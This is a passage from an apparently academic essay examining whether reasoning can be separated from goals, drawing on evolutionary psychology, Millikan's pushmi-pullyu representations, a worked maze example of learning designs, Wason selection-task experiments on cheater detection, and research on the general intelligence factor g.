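Delton and Sell (2014) make the same case in *The Co-Evolution of Concepts and Motivation*, using examples from cooperation and conflict. They summarize it as "no motivation without representation". They point out that a fear of predators is no use to an animal that doesn't know what predators are or how to respond to them.

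One concept in this research is the free rider, someone who benefits from a joint project without contributing to it. Cooperation can last only if people punish free riders or keep them out of later projects. Delton, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *The Psychosemantics of Free Riding*, argue that failing to contribute is not enough to make someone a free rider, because people also fail by accident. Suppose two hunters come home with nothing, one because he twisted his ankle and the other because he slept all day. A record of the meat each delivered would not distinguish them. People need to know whom to punish, which explains why the concept excludes those who fail by accident.

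This is a convincing account of how motives shape concepts, and it makes it unlikely that evolution gave people drives and left all their concepts to general learning. But Delton and Sell's phrase covers only the dependence of motives on concepts. People may still be able to use a concept without the motive that shaped it. The hunter who slept all day can use the concept of a free rider to work out which excuse will sound best, and a novelist can use it to build a character. To show that knowledge and goals are inseparable, Tooby and colleagues would have to show that using concepts in this way is impossible, or at least rare.

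The best argument that reasoning can't be separated from its goals comes from drives that work without the animal having a goal in mind. Tooby and colleagues think that an animal usually avoids a snake not by picturing a bite and working out how to prevent it, but probably because being near the snake is unpleasant, and more so at shorter distances. Sexual attraction may likewise consist of many steps that are each attractive in themselves, whether or not the animal foresees where they lead. Such a drive contains no description of its goal that could be replaced with a new one. A mind made up entirely of these drives would have no reasoning that could be separated from its goals. People evidently have some of these drives, but they can also picture a snake bite and plan a route that avoids it.

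### A common scale for choosing

Even a mind with many specialised drives has to choose between them. If a python has seized a child, the parent must approach the snake to pull the child free, and cannot retreat at the same time. Tooby and colleagues conclude that the mind must convert feelings as different as fear and tenderness into amounts on one scale.

An animal needs more than a ranking of its options, because it also has to take account of the odds. Suppose it prefers honey to berries, and has a one in ten chance of finding honey and a nine in ten chance of finding berries. If honey is worth 5 and berries are worth 1, looking for honey is worth 0.5 on average and looking for berries 0.9. If honey is worth 20, looking for it is worth 2 and is the better choice, even though the order of preference is the same. Tooby and colleagues point out that animals do change course when the chances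 of success change, so their brains must be using something like these amounts.

They treat this as a concession to economists and learning theorists, who they think mistake a small part of motivation for the whole. Even if the part is small, it weakens their conclusion. A process that chooses by comparing amounts needs an amount for each option, but it works the same way whether hunger, fear or love set that amount. If something new set the amounts, the same process could serve a new end. Their closing statement is also milder than their argument. They write that knowledge and motivation "often cannot be intelligibly separated" and that they do not deny the existence of general mechanisms for motivation.

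The amounts on the common scale could attach either to outcomes, such as the child being safe, or directly to actions, such as turning left. The maze example below shows how much this difference matters.

### Values and the standard of proof

Tooby and colleagues make a further argument about beliefs rather than concepts. A hominid's shortest path runs under a tree that might hide a leopard. Walking around the tree burns a few extra calories, and being attacked means death, so the hominid should act as if the leopard is there even if the tree is empty 999 times out of 1,000. Hunters looking for a leopard might not bother to search the same tree, given the same information. Tooby and colleagues infer that a brain built for action cannot set its standard for accepting something as true without reference to what it values.

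Suppose a walker loses 5 units by taking the detour and a million if attacked. With a one in a thousand chance of a leopard, walking under the tree has an expected loss of 1,000, so the walker should go around. If searching the tree takes 50 units of effort and a leopard is worth 10,000 to a hunter, the search brings in 10 on average, so the hunter should not bother. Both decisions use the same probability estimate, and values come in only afterwards.

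The inference that values are built into knowledge holds for a brain that stores only a verdict, "leopard" or "no leopard". Such a brain must settle in advance how much evidence is enough, and since the right amount for the walker is wrong for the hunter, it would need a separate verdict for each purpose. Tooby and colleagues think the human brain may do this with kinship. A woman may register the same man as a closer relative for avoiding incest than for giving help, because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. A brain that stores degrees of confidence can instead use one stored belief for opposite purposes. Experiments are needed to find out when brains store verdicts and when they store degrees of confidence.

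### General learning with built-in goals

Burkart and colleagues describe a design that fits most of what Tooby and colleagues say but not their conclusion. An animal with general learning abilities faces what they call the functionality problem, which is that it may learn responses that work well in some immediate sense but do nothing to help it survive and reproduce. For example, a young animal might become expert at stacking pebbles.

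On this account, evolution can solve the problem by supplying goals and leaving the animal to learn how to reach them. An animal might be born with a template of a safe burrow or good food and learn for itself where to dig or forage. It can also acquire goals from others, for example by following its mother and learning what a good sleeping place is like. Copying adults is usually safe, since they have survived and often bred.

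Other built-in tendencies steer what the animal notices. While looking for berries, it may be quick to spot small red things, and when a bird of prey appears, it may notice only places to hide. Experience can have similar effects. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, but genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from communities that don't use tools do not see it that way.

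In this design, the first values don't come from experience, there are several of them, and each comes with a way of recognising its object. But the same ability to learn serves all of them. So the first three steps of Tooby and colleagues' argument could be true and the last one false. Burkart and colleagues propose this as a way general abilities could evolve, but showing that animals have such abilities requires separate evidence.

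Research on the brain's motivational systems offers some support for a design of this kind. According to *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality*, the body has separate detectors for needs such as water, energy and sodium, but they all work through one general-purpose system that makes an animal explore and search. *Primary process emotion, identity, and culture* likewise treats cognitive abilities and motivation as complementary but separate domains. It draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven basic emotional systems in mammals, including fear, care and play. Researchers can trigger each system by stimulating distinct regions deep in the brain.

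If thirst and hunger share one system for searching, then at least part of what an animal uses to pursue a goal is not specific to that goal. But the evidence covers only a few bodily needs, and it does little to show whether the shared system could serve a goal that evolution had never connected to it. It also does not establish that an animal can use what it learned while thirsty when it is hungry.

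### Signals that describe and direct at once

The philosopher Ruth Millikan offers a way to think about minds in which knowing and wanting are not yet separate. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper can use the list to decide what to buy, and if the bag doesn't match the list, the mistake is in the bag. Someone else can use the list to record what is in the bag, and then the mistake is in the list. Millikan calls the first use directive, as desires are, and the second descriptive, as beliefs are.

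Some representations both describe and direct. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call describes, because it works properly only if there is food, and it directs, because its function is to bring the chicks to eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads a chick straight to running, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting its desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion. If so, the chick has no knowledge of where the food is that is separate from being moved to go there.

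Millikan thinks pure beliefs, which carry information with no instruction attached, came later and demand more of an animal. Neither information nor a goal is useful alone, so an animal with separate beliefs and desires must be able to reason from both to an action. Such an animal can also store facts it has no present use for and want things it does not yet know how to get.

Whether a representation both describes and directs can depend on how many uses it has. Millikan discusses evidence that a honeybee has an internal map, on which another bee's dance marks the position of nectar. If the bee only uses the mark to fly to the nectar, then the mark both describes and directs, like the hen's call. But bees reportedly ignore a dance that places nectar where they have previously found a large body of water. If so, the bee also checks the location against something it already knows.

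People seem to have some representations that combine facts with goals and others that keep them separate. Millikan suggests that an intention both directs a person's action and describes the future they should plan around. Social norms may work similarly, as when a parent tells a child "we don't eat peas with our fingers", which both reports a custom and enforces it. Yet a foreign visitor can learn the same custom as a plain fact and decide to ignore it, so people can separate a fact from a goal even when they first learned the two together.

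Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's general theory of meaning would make every representation both describe and direct. If so, the theory cannot draw the contrast she wants between a hen's call and a human belief. This is a problem for her account of what representations mean, but the practical contrast still holds, because one can still ask whether a stored state leads to a single action or can contribute to many.

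Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, explained in the 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World* why evolution might have favoured stored states with many uses, an account Spurrett summarises in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*. The simplest arrangement is a detection system, in which one cue triggers one response. For example, a cockroach runs when its hairs detect a puff of air. This works as long as puffs of air usually mean predators. It works less well where cues are unreliable, often because other organisms produce misleading ones.

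Animals in such an environment benefit from combining several cues before they react and from having more than one possible reaction. An animal that does both has an internal state that isn't tied to any one cue or response. Sterelny calls this a decoupled representation and regards it as the beginning of belief. A monkey that keeps track of where a leopard is, using sounds, footprints and alarm calls, can use that information to flee, hide, or keep feeding at a safe distance. Christensen, in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, disputes some of the theory's main claims, so it is safer to treat it as a plausible account of how belief evolved than as established history.

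Sterelny saw less reason for desires to become decoupled, since an animal's own body gains nothing by deceiving it. Spurrett gives desire-like states a larger role, and argues that they could have evolved before beliefs. An animal with limbs that can walk, scratch or climb must constantly choose among these uses, and an internal ranking of its options would help it choose well even if it stored no picture of the world. It is much less plausible that beliefs evolved without desires. A road atlas contains information and has no goals, but selection would not keep an atlas in an animal's head unless the animal used it for something.

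This gives some support to Tooby and colleagues' claim that brains exist to control behaviour. Knowledge did evolve to help animals get what they wanted. But if Sterelny is even roughly right, knowledge that did not depend on any particular want was among the things that helped them most.

### A thirsty animal in a maze

A simple case shows the difference between these designs. An animal lives near a maze with two arms. The left arm leads to water and the right arm to food. The animal is thirsty, so water is worth 1 to it and food only 0.2. After exploring both arms many times, it regularly goes left. Then it drinks its fill and becomes hungry, so water is now worth 0 and food is worth 1.

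If water is to its left, an animal with a fixed reflex to turn left will find it when thirsty, but the animal will keep turning left when its needs change. Reflexes and other simple controls can still produce surprisingly specific behaviour. Spurrett describes giant sea slugs, which eat most animal matter they come across, including other slugs' eggs. A hormone stops their mouths from moving while they lay their own eggs, so they avoid eating them without needing to know that they have offspring.

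A stored-value learner is a system that stores only how well each action has paid. This one has a value of 1 for going left and 0.2 for going right, and it always picks the higher. After each visit, it moves the value of the arm it chose a fifth of the way towards the latest result:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (result − old value)

When the animal becomes hungry, going left still has a value of 1, so it goes left and finds water. Water is now worth nothing to it, so the value of going left falls to 0.8. It goes left again, and the value falls to 0.64. After seven visits the value is about 0.21, just above the 0.2 for going right. After the eighth it is about 0.17, so on the ninth visit the animal goes right and finds food.

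A planner stores what its actions lead to and works out what to do from whatever it currently wants. Suppose it has stored that the left arm of a maze leads to water and the right arm leads to food. On its first visit after becoming hungry, it compares the two outcomes, finds that food is now worth more, and goes right without having learned anything new about the maze.

| Design | What it has stored | First visit to the food arm after becoming hungry |
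|---|---|---|
| Fixed reflex | Turn left | Never |
| Stored-value learner | Left 1, right 0.2 | Ninth |
| Planner | Left leads to water, right leads to food | First |

The stored-value learner can fail more seriously when the animal becomes thirsty again. The value for going left stays at 0.17 because the animal no longer goes there. Food is worth 0.2 to a thirsty animal, so the value for going right will sink towards 0.2 but never fall below it. The animal will therefore never return to the water. Designers of such systems usually avoid this by making them occasionally try the lower-valued option.

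All three animals in the maze meet Tooby and colleagues' conditions. Their needs evolved, thirst and hunger have different standards of success, and each animal must recognise water to benefit from it. Yet only the planner's knowledge can be separated from its goals. Whether an animal can use its knowledge to serve a new want therefore depends on what the animal stores, which their argument does not settle.

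The example also shows that a learner can be completely domain-general and still be tied to its past goals. The stored-value learner has no specialised knowledge of water or food, and the same formula would work for warmth, company or money. But all it has kept from its experience is how much each action satisfied the goals it had at the time. Showing that an animal has a general learning mechanism is therefore not enough to show that its reasoning can serve a new goal. Ward (2026) proposes that a system really represents a goal only if the goal state helps to bring about an outcome in a way that does not depend on any particular behaviour. The planner's desire for food passes this test, since it would send the animal right in this maze and left in another, but the value attached to turning left fails because it favours only that one action.

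Real brains do something like stored-value learning. Spurrett cites 1997 work by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague on dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These neurons did not change their activity when an expected reward arrived, but fired strongly at an unexpected sign that a reward was coming. This fits the formula, in which a value changes only when the result differs from what the learner expected. The finding does not rule out planning, because one brain could use both methods.

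An animal's choice of arm does not always show whether it is planning or relying on stored values. A stored-value learner could keep separate values for thirst and hunger, and if it had been in the maze in both states, it would switch arms as promptly as a planner. The two differ when a need is new to the situation. A stored-value learner that has only been thirsty in the maze has no values for hunger there, while a planner can already work out where to go. To learn whether an animal's knowledge is tied to the motive under which it learned, experimenters therefore have to test it the first time it has a new need in a familiar situation.

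Even a planner can use only what it has recorded. If thirst directs an animal's attention to signs of water, it may walk past the food without registering it, and its map of the maze won't include the food at the end of the right arm. When it becomes hungry, it will have to search the maze as a new animal would. The most plausible form of Tooby and colleagues' claim is that an animal's motives influence which facts it picks up, so it knows more about what it has needed in the past, although a planner can use whatever it did pick up for any goal.

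## Reasoning experiments: the selection task

Most of the evidence on whether people reason better about the problems their ancestors faced comes from one puzzle, the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Wason wanted to know whether people naturally look for cases that would prove a rule false. Most people did not, except when the rule was about certain subjects, and psychologists still disagree about why.

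### The four cards

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, illustrate the selection task with the rule "if a person is a biologist, then that person enjoys camping". Each of four cards describes a different person, with their profession on one side and whether they enjoy camping on the other. The subject sees one side of each card and has to choose exactly the cards they must turn over to find out whether anyone breaks the rule.

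In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Here, only a biologist who doesn't enjoy camping would break the rule.

| Visible side | Logical label | Could the hidden side reveal a violation? | Turn over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | P | Yes, if this person doesn't enjoy camping | Yes |
| Chemist | not-P | No, because the rule covers only biologists | No |
| Enjoys camping | Q | No, because other people may enjoy camping too | No |
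| Does not enjoy camping | not-Q | Yes, if this person is a biologist | Yes |

Only 5 to 30% of people choose exactly the right two cards for factual rules like this one. Someone who picked a set of cards at random would be right one time in sixteen. Most people choose the biologist, but about half overlook the person who doesn't enjoy camping, and many needlessly choose the person who does. Familiar subjects help surprisingly little. People do badly even with the rule "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice".

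Yet about 75% of people solve the same puzzle when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. They check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, and ignore the cola drinker and the twenty-five-year-old. In the 1980s, the usual explanation was that people have seen or heard of underage drinkers, so they easily recall the case that breaks the rule.

### Rules about exchange

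Cosmides (1989) proposed in *The logic of social exchange* that the drinking rule is easy because it has the form of a social exchange, in which someone may have a benefit only if they meet a requirement. Biologists had argued that cooperation of this kind can't evolve unless cooperators can detect cheats, who take the benefit without meeting the requirement. Cosmides inferred that people have a specialised procedure that checks anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who hasn't met the requirement. For the drinking rule, the cards for these people happen to be the logically correct ones to turn over.

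To rule out memory, Cosmides used rules from invented cultures, such as a rule that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one version, cassava root is a scarce aphrodisiac, only married men have tattoos, and the elders made the rule to keep unmarried men away from the root. The subject must catch men who break it. In the other version, the rule is only an observation that an anthropologist wants to check, and the explanation is that tattooed men happen to live where cassava grows.

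Each experiment tested 24 Harvard undergraduates, who each solved four problems. In the first experiment, 75% chose the right cards when the story presented the rule as an exchange, and 21% did when it presented the rule as an observation. On a familiar factual rule about transport, 46% were right, and only 25% were right on an abstract rule that school documents with a certain letter rating must have a certain code number. The abstract rule also contained the word "must", so the word alone does not make the task easy. A second experiment replaced the law with a private bargain, "If you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root", and 71% were right.

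These results could mean that exchange helps people to think logically. Cosmides tested this by reversing the rule to "If a man has a facial tattoo, then he eats cassava root." Logically, only a tattooed man who doesn't eat cassava breaks this rule, but the cheat is still the man who eats cassava without a tattoo. In two experiments with reversed rules, 67% and 75% of subjects chose the cards that would expose the cheat. Only one of the 48 subjects gave the logically correct answer.

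The reversed rules are strong evidence that the students were not applying formal logic, but weaker evidence that they were using a special kind of inference, because they may have understood the sentence differently. Someone who has read the story would naturally take the reversed rule to mean that a man with a tattoo *may* eat cassava, and that others may not. Cosmides agrees that people fill in the missing "may", and attributes this to the specialised system. But people work out what speakers mean in all kinds of conversation, so a more general ability could also explain why they fill in the word.

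The basic effect is reliable. Gigerenzer and Hug (1992), in *Domain-specific reasoning*, repeated the first experiment with 93 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany. When the story made the rule an exchange, 94% were right, compared with 44% when it did not. This 50-point gap is close to the 54 points at Harvard, but the German students did about 20 points better on both versions. Gigerenzer and Hug suspect this is because German schools train students in mathematical proof. If so, people can learn to do better on the kind of rule that evolution supposedly did not prepare them for.

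### Permission, relevance and logical form

Three rival explanations accept that people do well on exchange rules but deny that they have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general schema for permission from everyday life. It consists of four rules:

1. If someone takes the action, they must satisfy the precondition.
2. If they don't take the action, they need not satisfy the precondition.
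3. If they have satisfied the precondition, they may take the action.
4. If they have not satisfied the precondition, they must not take the action.

A rule that fits this pattern brings all four inferences to mind, and the last draws attention to the not-Q card, which people usually forget. Permission rules include all exchange rules and many rules of etiquette and bureaucracy. Cheng and Holyoak tested an abstract permission rule, that to take "action A" one must first satisfy "precondition P". They found that 61% of people chose the right cards, against 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the comparison was unfair because only the permission problem restated its rule in other words and asked the subject to act as an authority checking on regulations.

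Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that the task mainly measures how people understand the rule. They proposed that people draw consequences from a rule in the order they come to mind, stop when the rule seems relevant enough, and choose cards that test those consequences. The point of a drinking-age rule is to prevent underage drinking, so people immediately think of the underage drinker. People can make sense of the camping rule without thinking of a biologist who hates camping. Sperber and his colleagues reported that with the right rule and story they could produce good performance on any topic.

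Fodor objected in 2000 that the easy and hard problems differ in logical form. The camping rule is a statement that may be true or false, and the subject has to test it. The drinking rule imposes a requirement on people who drink beer, and it remains in force even if half the people in the bar break it. Someone checking whether people meet a requirement will naturally look at those who seem not to, so Fodor saw no need for an evolved cheat detector to explain the difference.

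Some of the results from Konstanz fit Fodor's view. Gigerenzer and Hug used a rule that anyone who stays overnight in a mountain cabin must bring firewood. Of the subjects cast as a guard looking for hikers who broke the rule, 89% chose the right cards, compared with 53% of those cast as a visitor trying to find out whether the cabin had such a rule. Across four rules of this kind, people who were not looking for cheats did no better than people reasoning about rules that were not exchanges. Gigerenzer and Hug conclude that the search for cheats matters, not the exchange itself. But the guard is checking whether people obey a rule and the visitor is checking whether a claim is true, which is the distinction Fodor draws.

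### Holding the rule constant

Cosmides and colleagues answered these objections with experiments in which every rule was a permission rule and each person solved just one problem. In the first, tribal elders require anyone who does a certain activity to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. When the activity was "going out at night", 80% of the students chose the right cards, compared with 52% for "staying home at night" and 44% for "taking out the garbage". Undergraduates regard going out as a benefit, but not the other two activities. If the students were using a permission schema, they should have done equally well on all three rules.

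A second experiment used rules from the department store Sears. When sales over $30 needed a manager's approval, 72% of participants answered correctly. The share fell to 48% when blue inventory forms needed a manager's signature, and to 32% when blue forms had to go in a metal bin. Each group had 25 people, so the drop from 72% to 48% amounts to six people and is only just significant on a one-sided test. The steady decline across the three rules is more convincing.

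The best of these experiments kept the rule itself the same. About 350 people read that only students who live in Grover City may attend Grover High School, which is good because the city's residents pay high taxes for it. The subject supervises four volunteers who assign children to schools. Different versions of the story varied three things:

- The volunteers were either mothers assigning their own children or people with no children at school.
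- They either intended to break the rule or might have made innocent mistakes.
- They either could easily identify the children's documents or saw only code numbers.

When all three conditions for cheating were present, 64% of people chose the right cards, compared with 46% when two were present and 26% when one or none was. The permission schema and Fodor's account cannot easily explain this, because the rule had the same wording and logical form throughout.

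The results also count against the idea that people simply learn to notice when they are losing out. The taxpayers lose just as much if a child gets into the school by mistake as by cheating, yet people were much less likely to notice the mistakes. However, people readily notice accidental violations of precaution rules, such as a rule that anyone working with toxic gases must wear a gas mask. Cosmides and colleagues therefore propose a separate specialised system for avoiding danger.

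Relevance theory is harder to rule out, because it predicts that the story will affect which cards seem worth checking. Cosmides and colleagues reply that a violation should be most relevant when volunteers are cheating despite the code numbers, since it would show that the safeguards had failed. Yet only 46% of people chose the right cards in that case. This reply, however, depends on a judgement about what people find relevant. Someone could equally argue that code numbers make violations seem unlikely and so less worth looking for. Without an independent measure of relevance, the experiment cannot settle whether relevance theory explains the results, and the theory is harder to test than it should be.

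*Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* makes a more basic complaint about the method, arguing that evolutionary psychologists relied almost entirely on the selection task and that their hypothesis "has in fact not yet been tested". The complaint has some force. If a story leads people to suspect that someone is taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it, they can look for that person without reasoning from the rule. The experiments would then show only that people know what a cheat is and care about finding one, not that they have a special logic of exchange.

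In 2018, Marco Ragni, Ilaria Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird analysed 228 experiments that used the task. They favoured a general theory in which people first choose cards that match the rule and then, if they think further, look for counterexamples. Some subjects, instructions and ways of presenting the problem make this second step more likely. In this theory, content matters a great deal, but no evolved mechanism for exchange is needed. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence for the effect than for Cosmides's explanation of it.

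### The Shiwiar and patient R.M.

Cosmides acknowledged that her experiments did not test whether people are born with a tendency to develop the procedure or learn it from scratch. Harvard and Konstanz students grew up with shops, tickets and contracts, which could have taught them to look for cheats.

In *Cross-Cultural Evidence of Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides gave the selection task to the Shiwiar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Amazon rainforest of Ecuador. Cosmides and colleagues report that the Shiwiar showed the same pattern of reasoning about exchange as people in industrial societies. They also report that children can detect cheats at the age of three or four, the earliest age at which they can be tested.

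These findings make it unlikely that the skill comes from Western schooling or a market economy. But exchange occurs in every known human culture, and small children everywhere have to share and take turns, so a general ability to learn could produce the same skill in every culture. The evidence fits an evolved mechanism well but doesn't rule out a learned one.

Evidence also comes from a patient known as R.M., who had damage to the limbic system on both sides of the brain and did much worse on exchange rules than on precaution rules. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology, which Cosmides and Tooby founded, argues that damage to an all-purpose reasoning system should have impaired both. The two kinds of problem have the same logical form, and healthy people do well on both, so a general decline in reasoning does not easily explain the result.

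R.M. is only one patient, and the damage may not have been to a system for reasoning about exchange. The limbic system is important for emotion and social understanding. According to Cosmides and colleagues, detecting a cheat depends on judging other people's intentions and interests, which matters much less when checking whether someone is wearing a gas mask. R.M. might have kept a general ability to reason but lost some of the social information it needed. The case is good evidence that the brain handles exchange and danger at least partly separately, but weaker evidence that each has its own rules of inference.

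### General intelligence and evolved subjects

If people reasoned about exchange and precaution rules using only separate evolved mechanisms, those who do well on intelligence tests might have no advantage with such rules. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa had proposed something like this, arguing that general intelligence helps only with evolutionarily new problems. Earlier studies gave conflicting results, partly because they used very few problems.

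Scott Barry Kaufman, Colin DeYoung, Deidre Reis and Jeremy Gray tested the idea in 2011. As Kaufman explains in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, they gave people 70 problems on a computer that showed the cards one at a time. Some rules were arbitrary, such as "If the soda is diet, then it has to be in a purple container". Others concerned exchanges or precautions, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water. The participants also took tests of verbal, spatial and non-verbal reasoning, working memory, processing speed and learning, from which the researchers calculated *g*, the general factor.

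As in earlier studies, people found the precaution and exchange rules much easier than the arbitrary ones. But people with higher *g* were more accurate on all three kinds of rule. Accuracy was also consistent across the problems, with a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, so people who were good at spotting diet soda in the wrong container also tended to be good at spotting cheats. *g* did not predict how fast people answered, and Kaufman suggests that specialised mechanisms may contribute more to speed.

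This is strong evidence against Kanazawa's proposal, at least for problems that people work through deliberately. It makes it hard to treat reasoning about exchange as entirely independent of the rest of a person's intelligence. Specialised mechanisms could still exist, because a mechanism could make exchange rules easier for everyone while general ability still separated the better reasoners from the worse. The result also doesn't establish that a single general reasoner solves all the problems. Every problem was a written story, so reading and concentration probably contributed to the correlation.

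### Reasoning on behalf of an assigned party

The most useful experiments on the question of goals kept the rule the same but changed which side the subject took. Gigerenzer and Hug used the rule that employees who work at the weekend get a day off during the week. The employer can cheat by refusing the day off to someone who worked on Saturday, and an employee can cheat by taking a day off without having worked at the weekend. Some students read a story that put them in the employee's place, and others read one that put them in the employer's. Both groups saw the same four cards and had to check whether anyone had violated the rule.

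Two other rules worked in the same way. One gave a pension to former employees who had worked for a firm for at least ten years, and the other gave a subsidy to homeowners who installed modern heating.

| Rule | Assigned role | Chose cards that could expose the other side | Chose cards that could expose their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day off | Employee | 75% | 2% |
| Day off | Employer | 61% | 15% |
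| Pension | Employer | 70% | 0% |
| Pension | Former employee | 64% | 11% |
| Subsidy | Environmental official | 81% | 0% |
| Subsidy | Home owner | 59% | 17% |

Six of the 93 students made some of the choices in the last column. They reported afterwards that they had deliberately applied formal logic, and they looked for a P without a Q whichever side they were on. For the other students, the assigned role largely determined the answer. Holyoak and Cheng argued in 1995 that their schemas could explain this too, if people pay most attention to the rights of the party whose side they take. The result is therefore less useful for deciding between theories of exchange than it first seemed, but in both theories people adopt the point of view the story gives them.

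The students were not environmental officials and presumably had no pensions to protect. They took up each party's interest because of a short story, and they used the same understanding of wages, pensions and days off to serve opposite interests. This is hard to reconcile with step 3 of the argument against Bostrom, at least for humans. If people could reason about exchange only in their own interests, a short story should not have led them to reason in someone else's.

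A defender of step 3 could reply that the goal hardly changed. Both the employer and the employee wanted to catch a cheat, and an evolved mechanism might leave open who is at risk of being cheated and take that from the story. Such a mechanism could serve anyone's interests in an exchange and still be useless for anything else.

One result suggests that people are more flexible than this. A German postal rule required a one-mark stamp on sealed envelopes. When students were asked to imagine being a postal official, 80% chose the cards that could reveal a sealed letter with too little postage. When they were asked to imagine being an employee checking a firm's outgoing mail, only 32% chose those cards, and 28% chose the cards that could reveal an unsealed letter with too much. Overpaying wastes the firm's money but doesn't cheat it, so a mechanism that only detects cheats should not have led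 students to check for it. Gigerenzer and Hug had not predicted this result and explained it only tentatively, but some students seem to have been pursuing the firm's interests in a broader sense.

The school experiments show that people can accept different assigned goals but be much better at achieving some than others. In one experiment, 68% of people chose the right cards when the volunteers might be cheating for their own children, but only 27% did when the volunteers were absent-minded elderly ladies who might have made mistakes. Both groups had the same rule, cards and instruction to find violations.

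So the goal affects how well people reason, as evolutionary psychologists would expect. But people still sometimes succeed without the evolved goal, and the difference between the Harvard and Konstanz students suggests that education can reduce the goal's effect. The argument against Bostrom requires that people lose the ability entirely without that goal.

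## Test scores: the general factor in people and animals

Intelligence tests compare people with one another, whereas experiments with the selection task compare how well people handle different problems. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, whatever the tests are about. At first sight, this counts against step 1 of the argument against Bostrom. If natural selection built the mind's mechanisms separately, one for each problem, someone with an excellent memory for places should be no more likely than anyone else to have a large vocabulary.

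### From correlations to a factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. Psychologists call it the positive manifold, which means that all the correlations between tests are positive. A correlation of 0 means that one score gives no help in predicting the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. Spearman proposed that every score has two parts, one due to a general factor, *g*, that all the tests share, and one specific to the test:

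score = loading × *g* + specific part

The loading is a number that shows how strongly the test reflects *g*.

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, on vocabulary, mental arithmetic, copying patterns with blocks and remembering lists of digits, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.4. If *g* is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings on *g*, so four equal loadings must each be the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in people's scores on it that *g* explains. Here *g* explains 40% of the variance, and the other 60% is specific to the separate tests.

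Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, including the variance specific to each test. For the same four tests, the first component explains (1 + 3 × 0.4) / 4, or 55%. Even four unrelated tests would give 25%, because each test makes up a quarter of the variance. A percentage from this method therefore means little without the number of tests used.

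Both methods only summarise correlations, and very different minds can produce the same correlations. For example, a mind could contain 100 independent processes, with each test drawing on 40 of them at random and each score being the sum of how well those 40 work. Any two tests would share 16 processes on average, because each process used by one test has a 40% chance of being used by the other. If the processes all vary equally, the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the number each uses, which is 16 / 40, or 0.4, on average. Most pairs of tests would have correlations between about 0.3 and 0.5, and the overall pattern would look much like the one that Spearman explained with a single factor.

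Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, used this kind of reasoning against Spearman in 1916. Factor analysis of the imaginary scores would again yield one factor that explains about 40% of the variance. But only two or three of the 100 processes would take part in all four tests, and none would be a general ability. Someone with a high *g* would have more good processes than most people. A general factor therefore doesn't prove that a general mechanism exists, because a mind made of many specialised parts can also produce a general factor if different tasks use some of the same parts.

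*g* is also a property of a group, and *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that it does not measure how general any one agent is. If a population consisted of exact copies of one brilliant person, nobody's scores would differ, so there would be no correlations and no *g*, even though each member could solve every problem on the tests.

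### The evidence in people

The positive manifold is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data in 1993, and the general factor, *g*, appeared so consistently that few psychologists now dispute its existence. Carroll's model has three levels, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities above them and *g* at the top. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they have acquired. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

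Most of the early data came from Western countries, where nearly everyone goes to school. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham therefore looked for *g* in 97 samples from 31 non-Western nations and found it in almost all of them. This result makes it unlikely that *g* is peculiar to Western culture. *Illusory Essences* cites it while warning psychologists, fairly, against treating a statistical pattern as a fixed essence inside people.

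*g* also depends little on which tests a psychologist chooses. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group takes two different and varied sets of tests, the two general factors rank people in nearly the same order. *g* predicts school results, job performance and length of life, usually better than any specific ability does.

Test scores depend on what people take the goal of the test to be. Robert Sternberg, in a reply to Burkart and colleagues, recalled a 1971 study in which Michael Cole and colleagues asked Kpelle people in West Africa to sort objects into groups. The researchers expected them to sort by category, such as putting tools with tools. The Kpelle participants sorted by use instead, and seemed unable to do otherwise. But when the researchers asked them to sort as a stupid person would, they sorted by category easily, which showed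 they had the ability all along. The study is a reason to be wary of comparing scores across cultures, and a small example of people applying one skill to whichever goal the situation calls for.

### What could produce a general factor

Most psychologists who use the idea of *g* treat it as a cause. On this view, people differ in some general mental ability, or in some general property of their brains such as speed, and the difference affects their score on every test. The alternative is that *g* is a result of the scores, as social status is a result of income, education and occupation. A rise in income raises someone's status, but no separate quantity called status produced the rise in income.

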